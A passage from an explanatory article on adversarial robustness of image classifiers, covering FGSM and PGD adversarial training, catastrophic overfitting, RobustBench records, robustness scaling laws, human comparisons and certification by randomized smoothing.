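The second step treats r as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted the same limitation in FGSM training. According to Danskin's theorem, this doesn't matter if r truly maximizes the loss, because a small shift in r then has no first-order effect on it. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since networks with ReLU units aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments, though, the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

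FGSM training solves the same problem approximately, by treating the loss as linear. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with seven steps of 2 grey levels, within a budget of 8. They trained only on the perturbed images and used a wider network. Network size mattered, because their smallest networks could learn to classify clean images with ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training.

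### How one-step training fails

FGSM training computes the loss at only one perturbed point per image. In the curved four-pixel example, the score was 0.20 after a sign step of 0.20 but −0.05 after a step half as long. FGSM training with a budget of 0.20 would use only the harmless end point and could leave the error at the shorter step uncorrected. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, links the vulnerability of FGSM-trained networks to iterative attacks with sharp curvature near the data, which it attributes to the linear approximation.

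With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that this can change suddenly. The table gives accuracies for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with L∞ budgets in grey levels.

| Training method | AutoAttack, budget 2 | AutoAttack, budget 4 | AutoAttack, budget 8 | Clean images, budget 8 |
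|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 61.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% |
| RS-FGSM, from a random start | 71.5% | 54.9% | 35.8% | 80.1% |
| N-FGSM, after stronger noise | 73.1% | 59.8% | 41.7% | 74.7% |
| lᵖ-FGSM, with a different norm and no noise | 76.1% | 62.1% | 42.4% | 79.8% |

At a budget of 8, the FGSM-trained network has the highest clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, so measuring only clean accuracy would miss the problem. Random noise helps in the second and third methods, but only as a starting point for a gradient step.

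The 17.9% error rate from 2014 may therefore overstate the network's robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network only with FGSM, and perturbations computed on the original network caused slightly more errors (19.6%) than those computed from the adversarially trained network's own gradient. This is a warning sign of gradient masking. The experiment still shows that FGSM training protects against FGSM far better than training on random noise does, but it doesn't show how the network would have done against PGD.

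### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table shows the most robust network in each category and the clean accuracy of the best ordinary network that Bunzel found.

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, best ordinary network |
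|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ = 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ = 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ = 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy also counts a network's errors on clean images. If we leave those out, AutoAttack under L∞ budgets changes the label of about a fifth of the images that the best CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks classify correctly. Networks without adversarial training do far worse, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all of them to below 10%.

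The last column makes the loss of accuracy from robustness look larger than it is, because the best ordinary networks often have a different design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the category. In the 2014 experiment, FGSM training instead improved clean accuracy, lowering the larger maxout network's error rate on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

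All four records belong to MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, it is only 1.6 points ahead of an earlier network with the same architecture. This suppression could also mask gradients, and AutoAttack alone can't rule that out, so the method should be tested with an attack designed for it.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen more slowly since 2020, by about 2.5 points a year compared with about 7 before. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues described in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The best network on RobustBench had reached 65.9% by November 2020, and MeanSparse raised the record to 75.3% in 2024. Extra training data accounted for much of the early progress, as the best network without it had reached only 57.1% by late 2020.

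Bunzel found no models from after 2024 on the leaderboard. Robustness may have stopped improving, or researchers may have moved on to other problems or stopped submitting their models.

### What more computing power can buy

The network with the same architecture comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after training on 500 million samples, most of them pictures made by image generators. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large amount for pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. With the usual ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

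To see what larger networks and more data would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks and fitted a formula to their loss on perturbed images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the results. They also adjusted B and E for the quality of the synthetic images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. The formula therefore predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

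According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for its training data. So Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. They also estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best network needed. This estimate is much less certain than the formula's predictions at smaller scales, because nobody can check the fit over that range.

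*Generalist++* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely used adversarial training at the scale of ImageNet because it takes so much computation. To reduce this, its own ImageNet runs use three PGD steps instead of ten.

### Comparing the networks with people

Bartoldson and colleagues also measured human performance on CIFAR-10. Three team members classified the 2,629 perturbed images that their best network had got wrong, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, human accuracy on the full set is 90.46%, about 15 points above the best network on RobustBench.

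Some of the remaining errors are on images that no longer show their original class. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth participant and called an image valid if at least two of the four named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

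The human figures are rough because there were only three participants, all from the research team. The comparison also favours people, because AutoAttack computed these perturbations to fool the network, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. The experiment on monkey neurons described earlier came closest to doing that, and the neurons were slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. So we know that networks do worse than people on images designed to fool networks, but we don't know how people would do against an equally strong attack on their own vision.

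### A guarantee from random noise

Random noise can provide a guarantee if the classifier votes on many noisy copies of an image. This method is called randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. Train a base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.
2. Make 100,000 noisy copies of the test image with the same σ, and classify each one.
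3. Choose the class with the most votes, and calculate a lower confidence bound p for the probability that the base classifier picks this class in noise.
4. If p is above 0.5, output the class with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change the class that the base classifier outputs most often when noise is added.

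To see why, note that perturbing the image by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change suddenly. The share of correct votes falls fastest if the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to r. If 90% of the copies are on the correct side of such a boundary, the boundary is 1.28σ, or 0.64, from the image. Since this is the worst case, any smaller shift leaves more than half of the copies correctly classified, whatever the boundary's shape.

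Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a more general formula that also uses the probability p₂ of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

If the runner-up class has a probability of at most 0.05 and the remaining 5% is spread over other classes, the radius in the example rises from 0.64 to 0.73. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that setting p₂ = 1 − p gives the simpler formula, which is safe but slightly too cautious. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

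The number of copies limits the radius too. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound for p is about 0.897 and R is 0.63. If all 100,000 do, R is still only about 1.9, because p could be slightly below 1. With the usual settings, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

### Why this doesn't contradict the 2014 result

The 2014 networks made a single prediction for each image, whereas the guarantee applies only to a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The base classifier can still misclassify an image very close to the clean one, and the vote will be correct as long as the classifier labels most of the noisy copies correctly. Training on noise makes the base classifier label those copies more consistently. According to *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), greater consistency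 leads to a stronger guarantee.

The size of the attack is just as important. An FGSM step of 0.25 on an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of up to 7. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 also has a length of about 7, but with p = 0.9 the certified radius is only 0.32. Even if the 2014 networks had used a vote, this guarantee would have covered less than a twentieth of the attack's length.

The √d factor appears again here, because noise has a length of about σ√d while the certified radius is a small multiple of σ. On a colour image with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of 194 and leaves little of the picture visible. A perturbation at a radius of 0.64, spread evenly over the same image, changes each value by only 0.42 grey levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by 2.9 grey levels.

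Certification by smoothing only has to estimate how often the most common label appears among noisy copies of an image, and 100,000 copies give the same precision for an image of any size. Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism of random tests to this method, but it doesn't need to find rare errors. Its practical drawbacks are that the certified radius is small and each certified image takes 100,000 runs.

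Within the certified radius, a certificate is stronger evidence of robustness than an AutoAttack result, because no attack can change the vote there unless the certificate is wrong, which has a 0.1% chance. A better attack can still lower the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

### What the gradients of robust networks look like

Adversarial training also changes what a network responds to. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the first-layer weights of their FGSM-trained network were more localized and easier to interpret than those of the normally trained network.

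Salvatore and colleagues obtained recognisable animals by following the gradients of a highly robust network. A CIFAR-10 network with 60% robust accuracy also produced them, but only for dogs and horses. On ImageNet, the images from more robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects, and their mixture of coarse and fine detail was closer to that of photographs, though not the same. Most images from robust networks still look like noise, so a recognisable gradient image isn't a reliable sign of robustness. Such images can even appear without any robustness, as they did with the failed ensemble defence.

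Robust networks are also sensitive to changes in different directions than ordinary networks are. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images. PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, while those computed on a second adversarially trained network lowered it to 64.2%.

The directions that fool robust networks are more likely to also affect people. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, 39% of the 727 invalid images led most of the human participants to the same wrong answer as the network. They also cite work from 2023 which found that perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary networks, even when people had plenty of time.

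Adversarial training therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to flip a label without changing what people see. At 8/255, most of the images that fooled Bartoldson's network were still valid by their rule. The participants only had to name the object, though, so they may have noticed the changes. An experimenter who attacks a robust network should ask people both whether they notice a change and what the picture shows, because a change that looks like part of a natural object may be hard to recognise as an alteration yet still make a person see a different animal.
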